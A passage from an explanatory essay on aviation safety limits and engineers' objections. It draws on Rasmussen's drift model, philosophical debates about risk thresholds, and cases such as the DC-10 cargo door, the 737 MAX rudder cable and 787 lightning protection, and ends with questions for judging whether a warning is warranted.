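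People might stop before a system became unsafe if they could see how close it was, but redundancy tends to hide this. When a system has several protections, skipping one usually has no visible effect. Whether it is safe to skip one also depends on whether other departments have skipped theirs.

Rasmussen used the March 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium as an example. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident shows decisions in several organisations. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had moved it to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense as a way to cut costs in one department. Rasmussen thought that preventing the final mistake would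 only have postponed such an accident until another mistake caused it.

Rasmussen drew on court reports about Zeebrugge, the chemical accidents at Flixborough and Bhopal, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Because these cases all ended in disaster, they cannot show how often organisations under similar pressure notice the drift and stop. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned his account into a computer simulation, which reproduced the drift. This shows that the pressures he described could be enough to cause it, but not that they did so on the Zeebrugge ferry. Airlines have also become much safer during decades of fierce price competition, so cost pressure does not always make organisations less safe.

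Drift can be hard to notice even when people record every step. Suppose an airline inspects a valve every 1,000 hours and extends the interval by 10 per cent eight times, each time because the last extension caused no trouble. The interval is then 1,000 × 1.1⁸, or about 2,140 hours, and a latent failure is more than twice as likely to be present. Each extension looks small compared with the last interval, but under a fixed limit the airline must compare the new interval with the limit instead.

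Pariès recommended that organisations map and monitor the trade-offs they have agreed to, which would also reveal that the interval had doubled. But a record only helps if someone has the authority to stop the next extension and some idea of how long an interval is too long.

Rasmussen preferred making the boundaries visible and giving people practice in working near them to adding larger margins, because people tend to use up the extra margin. Drivers whose cars have anti-lock brakes, for example, may drive faster. He also thought safety campaigns worked only as long as managers kept them going. He suggested that working close to a known boundary could be safer than relying on a large margin that wears away unpredictably. His work therefore supports setting limits whose purpose people understand, rather than relying on strictness alone.

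### Limits that other people can rely on

An airliner's designers work in many companies, and few of them know the whole design. A supplier designing a wing actuator needs to know what loads the actuator must bear, but not how the manufacturer balanced weight against damage tolerance. If the manufacturer reconsidered the safety factor for each part, every change could force several suppliers to redo their work.

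A fixed limit is also easier for an outsider to check. When the Boeing 777X fuselage split at 1.48 times the limit load, anyone who knew the requirement could see that it had fallen short. But in a trade study, such as the earlier example of three wing panels, two honest reviewers could choose different panels without either making a mistake, because they valued damage tolerance differently.

A fixed limit has these advantages only if people can tell whether a design meets it. The duty to eliminate significant latent failures "as far as practical" is legally binding, but two engineers may disagree about what is practical. A requirement for two separate hydraulic systems is much easier to check, although it leaves designers less freedom.

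### What fixed limits get wrong

That loss of freedom can keep better designs off the market. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules, by which time the technology might have changed. A rule requiring three hydraulic systems, for example, would have prohibited the design of the Airbus A380. Large jets traditionally had at least three hydraulic systems to move their control surfaces, but Airbus gave the A380 two hydraulic systems and two electrical ones, which saved weight and made a single kind of fault less likely to disable all of them.

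Legislators can avoid this by setting the required result and leaving the method open. Rasmussen gave the example of a US law that requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Such a law goes out of date more slowly, but he noted that safety then becomes one of several criteria in ordinary business decisions, where cost pressure is strongest. The one-in-a-billion guideline is a compromise between the two approaches. It leaves designers free to choose any arrangement of systems, but regulators have to accept a calculation they can't test directly.

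A design can also meet every limit its makers believe applies and still be unsafe, as the original MCAS may have been. Limits may even make such designs harder to spot if engineers stop looking for dangers once they have shown compliance. Too many limits can weaken all of them. Rasmussen observed that people hardly ever follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by doing so. Staff who have to break some rules to get their work done may find it harder to recognise the few they must never break.

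A limit may also move a danger instead of removing it. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that passengers could not force open. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out behind such a door and flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The FAA similarly feared that requiring child seats on aircraft would increase road deaths, because some families would drive instead of flying.

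A limit can still be worth having if it creates a new danger, because the new danger may be much smaller than the one it reduces. Pariès recalled drivers who refused to wear seat belts in case a fire trapped them. This can happen, but crashes in which a belt saves someone are far more common. Whoever sets a limit has to weigh the two dangers at least once to find out whether it does more good than harm.

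### When two permitted risks make a forbidden one

Some philosophers defend absolute prohibitions because they believe certain acts are wrong however much good they would do, not because estimates can be poor. Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that nobody may knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. This view is hard to apply when people do not know whether an act is of the forbidden kind.

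Smith and Jackson (2006) raised the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with an example that Tarsney (2018) retells in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. You can stop each skier only by shooting him. Under your moral theory, you should kill a deliberate attacker to save his victims, but you must never kill an innocent person. You can't be sure whether either skier knows what he is doing.

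Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible answers:

- Forbid any chance of killing an innocent person. This would rule out almost every action, since hardly anything is completely free of risk.
- Forbid only certain killing. The prohibition would then almost never apply, because people are hardly ever certain.
- Forbid the act when the chance is above some threshold, such as 5 per cent.

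The threshold looks sensible until there are two decisions. If each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent, you may shoot either. But the chance that at least one is innocent is:

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784, or 7.84 per cent

Shooting both therefore breaks the 5 per cent limit, although each shot alone is within it. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if two acts are each acceptable whether or not you do the other, doing both is acceptable.

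A risk limit for each failure condition has the same structure. If the limit is one in a billion, two catastrophic conditions at 0.8 in a billion each both pass, but their combined risk is 1.6 in a billion. This is not a problem for the FAA, because regulators chose the figure as a share of a larger total and never claimed that risk becomes morally intolerable at that point. Still, each of the main philosophical replies suggests a different way to set such a limit.

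One reply is to apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer attributes roughly this view to Hawley's *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). You may shoot one skier, but then you may not shoot the other. For an aircraft, this would limit the total risk from all its failure conditions, so a designer who added a risky system would have to make the others safer. British regulators tried this for Concorde and found it impractical.

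Huemer's main objection to applying the threshold to a series of acts is that a long enough series will exceed any limit. For example, courts that hold millions of criminal trials will convict some innocent people even under a very cautious standard of proof. Similarly, if every condition were at the permitted limit, the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier would almost certainly lose at least one, so a limit on the whole series would ground that fleet. It is also unclear whose acts should count, since Airbus's allowance could shrink every time Boeing sold an aircraft.

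Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, argue that a threshold can work if the prohibition depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. The two skiers are different people, and neither faces more than a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both. You could not use the same reasoning to justify imposing two 4 per cent risks on one person.

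A limit based on this reply would apply to each person on board. All the failure conditions on a flight threaten the same people, so engineers would have to add up the risks. With 100 conditions, each with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour, a passenger who flew 20 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000, and a pilot who flew 800 hours would face 1 in 12,500. Pilots would therefore have the best claim to a stricter limit.

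A limit on each person's risk takes no account of how many people might die. Huemer objects that such a limit could forbid a soldier to take a 10.1 per cent risk of killing one innocent person, yet allow him to destroy one of ten cities at random, because each inhabitant would face only a 10 per cent risk. Aircraft regulators accept a mild version of this problem, since the one-in-a-billion guideline is no stricter for an airliner with 500 seats than for one with 100.

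Tarsney suggests that a believer in absolute prohibitions should judge each choice separately and never test the combination against the threshold. This comes closest to what regulators do with failure conditions, but he admits it has an odd result. If one bullet would kill both skiers, you could fire it only if you could also shoot them separately. What is permitted also depends on how one counts choices.

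How to count outcomes is also a practical problem for engineers. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, imagines someone choosing a painkiller from a pile of 10 million pills, ten of which are poisoned. Suppose we may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. The chance of poisoning is 1 in a million, which is too large to ignore. But if we treat each poisoned pill as a separate outcome with a chance of 1 in 10 million, we may ignore all ten.

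An engineer could do the same with a brake failure expected five times in a billion hours, by splitting it into ten rarer conditions according to cause. To guard against this, regulators define a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft. For the 1-in-1,000 limit on latent failures, they also add the probabilities together.

Smith proposes judging whether we may ignore an outcome by how abnormal it would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. Picking a particular poisoned pill from the pile needs no special explanation, so dividing the risk into ten smaller ones doesn't let us ignore it. The ban on catastrophic single failures has a similar advantage, because a designer cannot satisfy it by listing ten separate reasons why a bolt might break and giving each a tiny probability.

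Huemer would drop absolute prohibitions and give each moral reason a very large but finite weight, multiplied by the probability that it applies. Engineers can accept this and keep their limits, because limits can be useful without being absolute. But they then have to defend each limit by its results rather than by claiming that some risks can't be weighed against other considerations.

### Why people deny weighing lives against money

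Many people still find that idea appealing. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked participants to judge a fictional hospital administrator. In one version, he had to choose between paying $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. In another, two boys needed a transplant and he could save only one.

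Participants condemned the administrator for choosing the money over the boy. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he saved him at once. When he had to choose between the two boys, participants thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. Tetlock called a choice between a life and money a "taboo trade-off" and a choice between two lives a "tragic" one.

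These were reactions to a short story about a stranger, so they may not predict how people treat a real engineer. But they help explain why executives announce that they never compromise on safety. Pariès similarly wrote that people recoil from balancing something sacred against something secular. The findings may also help explain why the FAA's case against compulsory child seats emphasised road deaths over cost.

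The reaction is not good evidence that weighing is wrong, since participants disapproved of weighing even when it led to the choice they wanted. The reaction can also make aircraft less safe. Engineers who expect to be condemned for comparing deaths with dollars have a reason to leave the comparison out of their documents, where a colleague might have caught a mistake. A fixed limit eases this pressure because regulators can make the comparison openly when they write the rule, and engineers can then defend a design by showing that it meets the limit. But people who inherit the limit may forget that it came from a comparison and treat it as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

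### Which decisions suit a fixed limit

A fixed limit needs a cautious option, one that may waste money but is very unlikely to kill anyone. Carrying more lifeboats is such an option, and so is using a second sensor that the aircraft already carries. A limit that is too strict in these cases wastes little money, but hundreds of people may die if it is too lax.

A rule such as "always take the extra precaution" does not help when either choice could lead to a crash. The FAA faced such a decision in the dispute over interim take-off procedures for the 737 MAX, and officials had to compare the two dangers, even with poor data.

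Weighing each case also works well when mistakes are soon noticed and are not disastrous. For example, an airline can try a new pump, count the delays and change back. Weighing also makes sense once every option meets the limits, as with the three wing panels.

Even a well-chosen limit will need changing as knowledge improves. The worst time to reconsider it is when a finished aircraft is waiting for approval, because the cost of delay is then obvious while the benefit of the limit is only an estimate. Regulators can avoid much of the pressure this creates by changing the limit for every manufacturer at once, as the FAA did when it revised its rules on latent failures.

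## What became of disputed objections

An objection is a statement by someone with technical knowledge that a design or decision is unsafe or breaks a rule. Engineers have often raised objections when a finished aircraft was waiting for approval or already carrying passengers, when changes cost the most. Some well-known objections came before a crash, others are still unresolved, and a few look weaker now than when engineers made them.

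### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew off near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down. The collapse damaged the cables that controlled the tail, which ran through that floor. The pilots still landed at Detroit, and all 67 people on board survived.

Fifteen days later Dan Applegate, Convair's director of product engineering, wrote a memo to his superiors. Convair built the DC-10's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas. Applegate thought cargo doors would inevitably come open again within 20 years, and he expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. He had good evidence for the danger to the aircraft, because a door had blown open and the floor had collapsed during a pressure test on the ground in 1970, and the same thing had now happened in flight. He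 wanted Convair's most senior managers to persuade Douglas to correct the floor as well as the door.

J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's work on the DC-10, did not dispute the engineering. He replied that Douglas had known about Convair's concerns for years, and that raising them again might leave Convair paying for the changes. Convair's managers never sent the warning to Douglas. Accident investigators had separately recommended a safer door lock and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA ordered neither change. It let Douglas use service bulletins, which are a manufacturer's recommendations, to ask airlines to modify the door.

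On 3 March 1974 the same door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. Douglas had recorded fitting a part to stop anyone forcing the door handle shut over unlocked latches, but the part was missing. The FAA then made the door changes compulsory, and in 1975 it required wide-body airliners to have floors that could survive a large hole in the hold.

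The Turkish aircraft's crash does not prove that a crash was inevitable. Applegate's memo would have been persuasive even if that aircraft had landed safely, because two doors had already opened and two floors had already given way. He did not need to know how often doors would fail, since a vented floor protects the aircraft whenever one does. Similarly, the FAA engineer who wanted a steel box around the 787's battery did not need to know how often batteries would fail, since the box would protect the aircraft whenever one did.

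### The 737 MAX rudder cable

If an engine on a 737 MAX burst, fragments could cut the cable that moves the rudder. The pilots would then lose the rudder just when they needed it to keep the aircraft from swinging towards the dead engine. FAA rules require design precautions to "minimize the hazards" of a burst engine but do not ban this outcome outright, so the dispute was largely about what more Boeing could reasonably do.

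In 1997, while assessing an earlier generation of 737, the FAA had already told Boeing that it wanted more redundancy and separation in the controls near the engines, although it did not yet require them. It also warned that it would review the question if the engines became more powerful. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quoted that warning in their 2020 report.

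DeFazio and Larsen (2019), who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, described a dispute over the MAX's rudder cable in a letter to the FAA. In 2014 an FAA manager wrote that the cable lacked adequate protection. Boeing replied that changes would be impractical and mentioned the effect on "resources and program schedules". The FAA's airliner certification office at first rejected this argument. But in 2016 it completed an issue paper (a document that records how a manufacturer may show compliance) that gave Boeing a chance to comply without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to endorse the paper.

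The issue paper noted the "excellent" service record of the older 737's engine and said the FAA expected the new, larger engine to burst just as rarely. This argument was weak because the new engine had no comparable record. The argument was also not part of the formal finding of compliance.

The specialists took their objection to an internal safety review. Its oversight board appointed a panel of four engineers and two managers, which reported in January 2017. The panel concluded that the FAA did not have enough information to find the design compliant. It judged two design changes practical and said the older engine's record was not relevant to the new one. The oversight board agreed. The FAA certified the aircraft in March anyway, and in June the certification office upheld the issue paper. According to the House staff, the manager responsible said the FAA had followed all its rules,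 orders and procedures.

The House staff counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended a different outcome: 13 technical experts, four managers and a pilot. A statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website put the number at about a dozen. Either figure is high for a formal disagreement inside the FAA. But the officials had read much the same documents, so their views are not independent pieces of evidence. The panel's review is stronger evidence because its members were appraising other people's objection.

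Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, defended the process that December at a hearing of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. He said that the process encourages debate by design, that the managers are experts too, and that a manager may have a broader view. These points are reasonable in general, since a regulator could hardly function if any specialist could veto a design, but they don't answer the panel's specific finding that two changes were practical.

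Michael Collins, the former FAA engineer who also described the battery dispute, had sat on the oversight board. In written answers to the committee, he suggested that Boeing should have applied for an exemption. The FAA could then have given Boeing a fixed period to change the rudder controls, and the public could have commented. He thought European regulators had done something similar with the rudder of the Airbus A320neo. His proposal would have made the FAA say openly that it was accepting a known shortfall, and for how long, without anyone having to prove that the MAX was too dangerous to fly.

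In April 2018 a fan blade broke in the older type of engine on a Southwest Airlines 737. A piece of the engine's outer cover hit the fuselage and broke a window, and one passenger died. The piece did not come from a spinning disc, so the accident did not test the specialists' claim about the cable, but it did make the older engine's record look less reassuring. Almost seven years after the FAA made the rudder-cable decision, Duckworth (2024) was still criticising it in a letter to the agency. No MAX has crashed because engine debris cut the cable, but such a crash would probably be rare even if the specialists were right.

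### Lightning protection on the 787

Lightning strikes each airliner about once a year on average. On a metal aircraft, the current usually flows along the skin and leaves harmlessly. The 787's carbon-composite skin conducts electricity much less well, so current could jump between metal parts inside the wing and ignite fuel vapour.

Engineers disagreed about the 787's lightning protection long before it carried passengers. In 2006 Boeing expected its nitrogen inerting system to work at least 97 per cent of the time. The Seattle Times' *Building the 787* (2006) reported that Boeing believed this system and the other protections together would do better than the one-in-a-billion target. An engineer at the business-jet maker Cessna, who chaired an industry committee on lightning, thought that preventing sparks was essential and the nitrogen system was unnecessary.

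FAA rules required three independent protections against ignition, or two with monitoring for hidden failures. Manufacturers argued that neither was practical for some parts of a wing, according to an FAA policy memo (2009). The union representing about 190 FAA engineers formally objected to relaxing the standard for the 787. AVweb reported that the union welcomed the nitrogen system but pointed out that airlines could fly for up to ten days with it broken. A system that works 97 per cent of the time removes most of the average risk, but it doesn't protect passengers who fly while it is broken.

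Most fasteners in the original wing had three protections: an insulating cap on the outside, copper foil in the skin to spread the current, and a collar that made a tight fit. Boeing stopped fitting the caps in 2014 because they soon cracked in service and airlines found them expensive to maintain. It later decided to remove the foil from the areas that lightning was least likely to hit. The foil added weight and cost, and airlines had to pay for repairs when lightning damaged it.

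By the time the FAA ruled on the change, Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without foil. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversaw Boeing rejected the design because Boeing had not shown that a fuel-tank explosion was "extremely improbable", which in this case meant no more than three in a billion flight hours. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision on 1 March. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told House staff that a manufacturer may build what it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it delivers only what the FAA has approved. That is true, but 40 finished sets of wings still put pressure on whoever decides.

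*FAA engineers objected to Boeing's removal of some 787 lightning protection measures*, a Seattle Times report reprinted by the Chronicle, gives the technical arguments on both sides. Boeing had useful new evidence from an engineering standards body, which in December 2018 had redrawn its map of where lightning strikes aircraft, using reports of more than 1,000 strikes. The new map put almost all of the 787's fuel tank in the zone least likely to be hit. Boeing also said the aircraft had several other layers of protection.

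Thomas Thorson, a senior FAA engineer, formally objected in June 2019. During the original certification, the FAA had let Boeing exclude the less protected parts in the low-risk zone from its total risk, because they added so little. Without the foil, about 90 per cent of the wing's fasteners had only one protection left, and the low-risk zone now covered most of the wing. Thorson thought Boeing had added up the risks wrongly, and that a corrected total would show the design was "potentially unsafe".

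The sum mattered because risks that are negligible individually can together reach the permitted limit. If 30,000 fasteners each had a 1-in-10-trillion chance per flight hour of igniting the fuel, the total would be three in a billion, which is the entire permitted risk. The new map reduced the estimated chance of a strike near each fastener, but removing the foil increased the chance that a strike would cause a spark. Settling the argument required estimating both effects.

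Thorson also objected that the FAA was letting Boeing assess the largest version, the 787-10, because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule. The FAA approved the change for that version on 28 June, and Boeing delivered one to KLM the next day.

In October the FAA asked Boeing for a numerical assessment of the explosion risk on every 787 configuration, because it was concerned about the combined effect of the design changes, manufacturing errors and protections that had worked less well than expected. In December Dickson told the House committee that the change had "no unsafe features" and that the aircraft were safe to operate. The FAA's request supports Thorson's view that someone needed to redo the risk calculation, but it does not show that his answer would have been right.

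No 787 fuel tank has exploded, but there have been too few lightning strikes to tell us much about such a small risk. If each aircraft flies 4,000 hours a year and is struck once in that time, the limit allows about one explosion for every 83,000 strikes. If aircraft without the foil have been struck 2,000 times in total with no explosions, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than one strike in about 670 causes an explosion.

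### Curtis Ewbank and synthetic airspeed

Curtis Ewbank worked on cockpit systems during the early development of the 737 MAX. Part of his job was to study past crashes and find ways to prevent similar ones. In 2014 he pressed Boeing to add synthetic airspeed, which the 787 already had, to check the physical sensors. He described this in an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second MAX crash, and the Senate Commerce Committee has published the complaint.

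Ewbank had a reasonable case at the time. An industry team had analysed 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and false sensor data had played a part in five. One was the 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines 737 near Amsterdam, where a single faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle to cut the engines' power. Ewbank also pointed out that six of the 18 cases involved 737s. This is weaker evidence, because the 737 was one of the world's most common airliners and would appear often in any such list.

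Boeing's other airliners gave pilots more help. On the 747 and 767, they could switch a display away from a faulty source. The 777 compared its sensors automatically and rejected bad readings. On the 737, a pilot with false readings had to keep looking at them until the fault cleared.

According to Ewbank, managers removed synthetic airspeed from a study of a new air-data computer and approved the rest. Engineers then proposed it separately. One manager and the chief project engineer both rejected it because of the cost, and the chief project engineer also objected that it might require more pilot training. Ewbank also wrote that his own manager had told him a change would get no support unless he could point to a previous 737 accident, and that a long list of incidents without deaths was not enough.

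A former senior Boeing employee, speaking anonymously, agreed that executives had considered the system and rejected it, but thought it would have been too complicated to add to a 1960s design on such a tight schedule. The former employee also thought Ewbank overestimated the system's effect on an aircraft with fewer sensors than the 787. Ewbank conceded that nobody could say for certain that it would have prevented the crashes.

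Synthetic airspeed would have protected the two aircraft only if engineers had connected it to MCAS, or if it had removed enough false warnings for the crews to work out what was wrong. Engineers who left the aircraft's second angle-of-attack sensor out of MCAS might not have used a third, calculated reading either. Comparing the two existing sensors, as the redesigned MCAS does, was a simpler remedy.

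Ewbank's general point, that an automatic system should not act on unchecked data, was therefore much stronger than his case for one particular remedy. Boeing's own practice supported the general point. He noted that a bank-angle warning developed at about the same time as MCAS compared two sources and did not activate if they disagreed.

In June 2020 Ewbank wrote to the Senate that correcting MCAS would not be enough. He expected other known flaws to overwhelm another crew, and said this was "just a matter of time". In *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*, Gates reported Boeing's reply that the MAX would be one of the most thoroughly scrutinised aircraft in history. The company would not comment on the complaint itself.

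The FAA let the MAX fly again that November without synthetic airspeed. Two years later Congress required a synthetic angle-of-attack reading across the whole fleet, on a delayed timetable. Ewbank's remedy was therefore largely adopted, although Congress acted in response to the crashes, not to a test of how much it would help. His prediction of another crash has not come true, but a few years is a short time to judge it.

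### Two complaints about the 787's fuselage

Vince Weldon, a senior engineer whom Boeing had dismissed in 2006, argued that the 787's composite fuselage was unsafe, first in a 2007 letter to the FAA and then on Dan Rather's television programme. In a crash that people could survive in an aluminium aircraft, he said, the composite might shatter instead of crumpling, then burn and give off toxic smoke. He also worried about lightning.

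Boeing rejected Weldon's claims and said it had dismissed him for threatening a supervisor. Weldon believed the dismissal was retaliation, but the US Labor Department turned down his complaint, largely because the 787's design broke no FAA rule. That decision concerned compliance and has little bearing on the engineering. The FAA's response, which is more relevant, was to write special conditions requiring Boeing to show that the 787 would protect people in a survivable crash as well as a similar metal aircraft would. Boeing relied on computer analysis and tests, including a drop test of a fuselage section.

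The best later evidence comes from a different aircraft, the Airbus A350, whose fuselage is also mainly carbon composite. On 2 January 2024 a Japan Airlines A350 hit a coastguard aircraft while landing at Tokyo's Haneda airport and caught fire. Five of the six people on the coastguard aircraft died, but all 379 on the A350 escaped, although the evacuation took about 18 minutes. The fire later destroyed most of the fuselage.

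A composite airliner had therefore been through a serious collision and fire without shattering or filling with deadly smoke before people could leave. This counts heavily against the broad form of Weldon's claim but doesn't refute all of it, because the A350 stayed largely upright and slid along a runway, and Weldon was also concerned about harder impacts. The first fatal 787 crash, in Ahmedabad in June 2025, was too violent to be a fair test. The aircraft hit buildings soon after take-off, and only one of the 242 people on board survived.

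Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, complained in 2024 about how the company joined the 787's fuselage sections. Workers are supposed to use thin pieces called shims to fill any gap wider than 0.005 inches (about 0.13 mm) between sections. Salehpour said workers had used force to close gaps and left many unfilled, which could put extra stress on the joints and wear them out early. He wanted Boeing to ground the fleet for inspection.

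Boeing accepted that 787s had gaps and other production faults, and had already stopped delivering most of the aircraft for well over a year, until August 2022, while it dealt with them. It disputed how dangerous the faults were. Boeing said it had put a test fuselage through 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the design life of 44,000, without finding fatigue. It also said that inspections of almost 700 aircraft in service had found none in the structure.

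The test is good evidence about the design, but its results apply to the whole fleet only if the test fuselage's joints were fitted at least as badly as those on the worst aircraft. The inspections cover real aircraft, but most of them were still young, and Salehpour's claim concerns what may happen later. An aircraft that has made two flights a day since the 787 entered service in 2011 has completed about 11,000 flights, a quarter of its design life. The evidence gives little support for grounding the fleet at once and much more for continuing to inspect the joints as the aircraft age.

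In *Boeing Whistleblowers Testify Before Senate*, Rev's transcript of an April 2024 hearing, the senator opening the session said that Boeing had isolated, transferred and threatened Salehpour for persisting. The senator also linked badly joined fuselage sections to the panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 that January, but investigators found that the panel came out because four bolts were missing, which has nothing to do with gaps on a 787. Boeing could also have retaliated against Salehpour even if he was wrong about the gaps.

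### How often objections are upheld

There are few figures on how many safety disclosures turn out to be correct, and they are easy to misread. In 2012 the US Office of Special Counsel, which receives disclosures from federal employees, reported that FAA employees had made 89 disclosures about aviation safety since 2007. The office had referred 44 of them for investigation, and the Department of Transportation had upheld 39 of those at least in part.

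That is a success rate of 89 per cent for the investigated disclosures. But the office refers a case only if it thinks the claim is likely to be true. If none of the other 45 disclosures had any merit, the rate would be 39 out of 89, or 44 per cent. Many of the cases also concerned air traffic control or inspections, where an investigator can check whether somebody broke a procedure. It is much harder to check an engineer's claim that a design will fail once in 100 million hours.

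"At least in part" can also cover very different results. FAA's *Formal Complaint Docket No. 2014-2, Final Response to Configuration Management Complaint* (2022) concerns a Boeing employee's two allegations, that Boeing had failed to oversee how an Italian supplier to the 787 tracked design changes and that Boeing had misled the FAA about it. An investigator could confirm the first allegation but find no evidence for the second, and the complaint would still count as upheld in a simple tally.

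Staff surveys measure something else, which is whether people feel able to object and expect anyone to listen. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the research organisation MITRE surveyed all 7,147 members of the FAA's aviation safety branch, and 1,814 of them replied, a response rate of 25 per cent. Of those who replied:

- 71 per cent believed their immediate manager supported safety.
- 69 per cent were comfortable reporting safety concerns.
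- 49 per cent said they did not report concerns because nobody would address them.
- 56 per cent of those in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure, for instance from industry, got in the way of safety decisions.

The second and third figures can both be true, although they look contradictory. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 per cent of respondents were comfortable reporting concerns but saw no point in it. One respondent complained that companies kept "going up the chain until they get the answers they want", which resembles what happened with the 787's foil.

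Three-quarters of the staff did not reply, so the results could be far from typical. About 890 people, 49 per cent of those who replied, saw no point in reporting concerns. The share across the whole branch would be 12 per cent if no one else agreed with them and 87 per cent if everyone else did. Neither extreme is likely, but unhappy employees may well have been keener to reply. MITRE also held 25 focus groups and 17 interviews, which help to explain the answers but do not remove this possible bias.

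In 2016, while it was certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its employees who acted as FAA designees. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told House staff that they knew of the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem. The answers suggest that some objections never reached anyone who could act on them, and that even a perfect record of written objections would therefore leave some out. They do not show how many technical decisions were wrong.

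### Why famous cases mislead

After a crash, investigators and journalists search the files for warnings, and they often find one. Nobody makes the same search after an aircraft retires safely. Suppose managers overrule 1,000 serious objections from engineers. Fifty of the objections concern real dangers, and each of those dangers has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a crash over the next 20 years. On average, there will be five crashes, and an engineer will have warned about the cause of each one.

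Only 50 of the 1,000 overruled objections, or 5 per cent, were right. Someone who reads only about the five crashes will miss this and think that overruled engineers are nearly always right. The other 995 objections were not all false alarms, since 45 of them concerned real dangers that happened not to cause a crash.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a warning. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, participants read about obscure historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who had been told a particular outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know. A reader who knows about the Paris crash may find Applegate's memo more obviously right than Hurt could have found it in 1972. This does not excuse Hurt, because he accepted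 the memo's engineering argument and objected on other grounds.

An absence of crashes can be just as misleading. The table shows how likely a fleet is to have no accidents of a particular kind, given the true rate of such accidents.

| True accident rate | Chance of none in 20 million flight hours | Chance of none in 100 million flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion hours | 98% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 82% | 37% |
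| 1 in 10 million hours | 14% | Less than 0.01% |

If burst engines caused the MAX to crash by damaging its rudder cable once every 100 million hours, the risk would be ten times the usual limit for a catastrophic condition. A fleet would still have an 82 per cent chance of flying 20 million hours without such a crash, compared with 98 per cent if the design just met the limit. A clean record of that length should therefore make the specialists' claim only slightly less believable. It would be much stronger evidence against a prediction of one crash every 10 million hours.

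Experience can settle a dispute sooner when the failure is common enough to be counted. For example, the FAA at first refused to let twin-engine airliners fly long routes over water, but it relented within a few years because airlines could count engine shutdowns. Severed rudder cables and exploding wing tanks are too rare to count in the same way.

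## How to tell a warranted warning from an overreach

People have to respond to an objection before they know whether the danger is real, so they can only judge it by the evidence available at the time. An objection is warranted if that evidence justifies what the objector wants done. It is an overreach if the objector asks for more than the evidence, or their own role, can support. Either kind of objection can turn out to be right or wrong about the danger.

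### Five questions about an objection

Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Is the objection about a fact, about whether a risk is acceptable, or about who has the right to decide?
2. Does the objector's expertise cover that claim?
3. What evidence would change the objector's mind?
4. How severe would the harm be, and could anyone reverse it?
5. Does the remedy fit the claim?

Suppose a specialist in metal fatigue predicts that a joint will crack within 10,000 flights. This is a factual claim that a test can support or refute. If she adds that cracking this early is unacceptable, she is judging a risk, which also depends on how easily inspectors can find the cracks and what a stronger joint would cost. If she insists that nobody may lengthen the inspection interval without her consent, she is claiming authority, which depends on the law and the company's procedures. A manager may be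 right to reply that the decision is his, but his authority is not evidence that the joint will last.

Her expertise covers the prediction. It also helps her judge the risk, because she understands what a cracked joint can do, but it doesn't entitle her to decide how much passengers should pay to avoid it. Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. For example, a specialist in aluminium may know little about how carbon fibre fails.

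An engineer who gives a warning should be able to name a result that would change her mind, such as a test joint that survives 40,000 simulated flights. If no result would, she may be expressing a value in technical language. It may be a good value, but her data can't support it. A manager who overrules her should also have to name a result that would change his mind.

How much proof a warning needs depends partly on how severe the harm would be and whether it could be undone. If inspectors can find a crack and repair it, the company can wait for more evidence, but not if the joint would break without warning and destroy the aircraft. Precautions can also do lasting harm, for example when delaying a safer aircraft keeps an older one flying.

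People often argue about whether an objector is right when they could already agree on a modest remedy. The remedies need different kinds of support:

| Remedy | What would justify it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | A specific concern that the people responsible don't know about |
| Delay | A severe possible harm, and some prospect of learning more or of conditions improving |
| Redesign | A danger likely enough to be worth the cost, or a breach of a fixed limit |
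| Refusal to sign | An honest belief that the statement above the signature is untrue or unproven |
| Veto | A legal or contractual right to make the decision |

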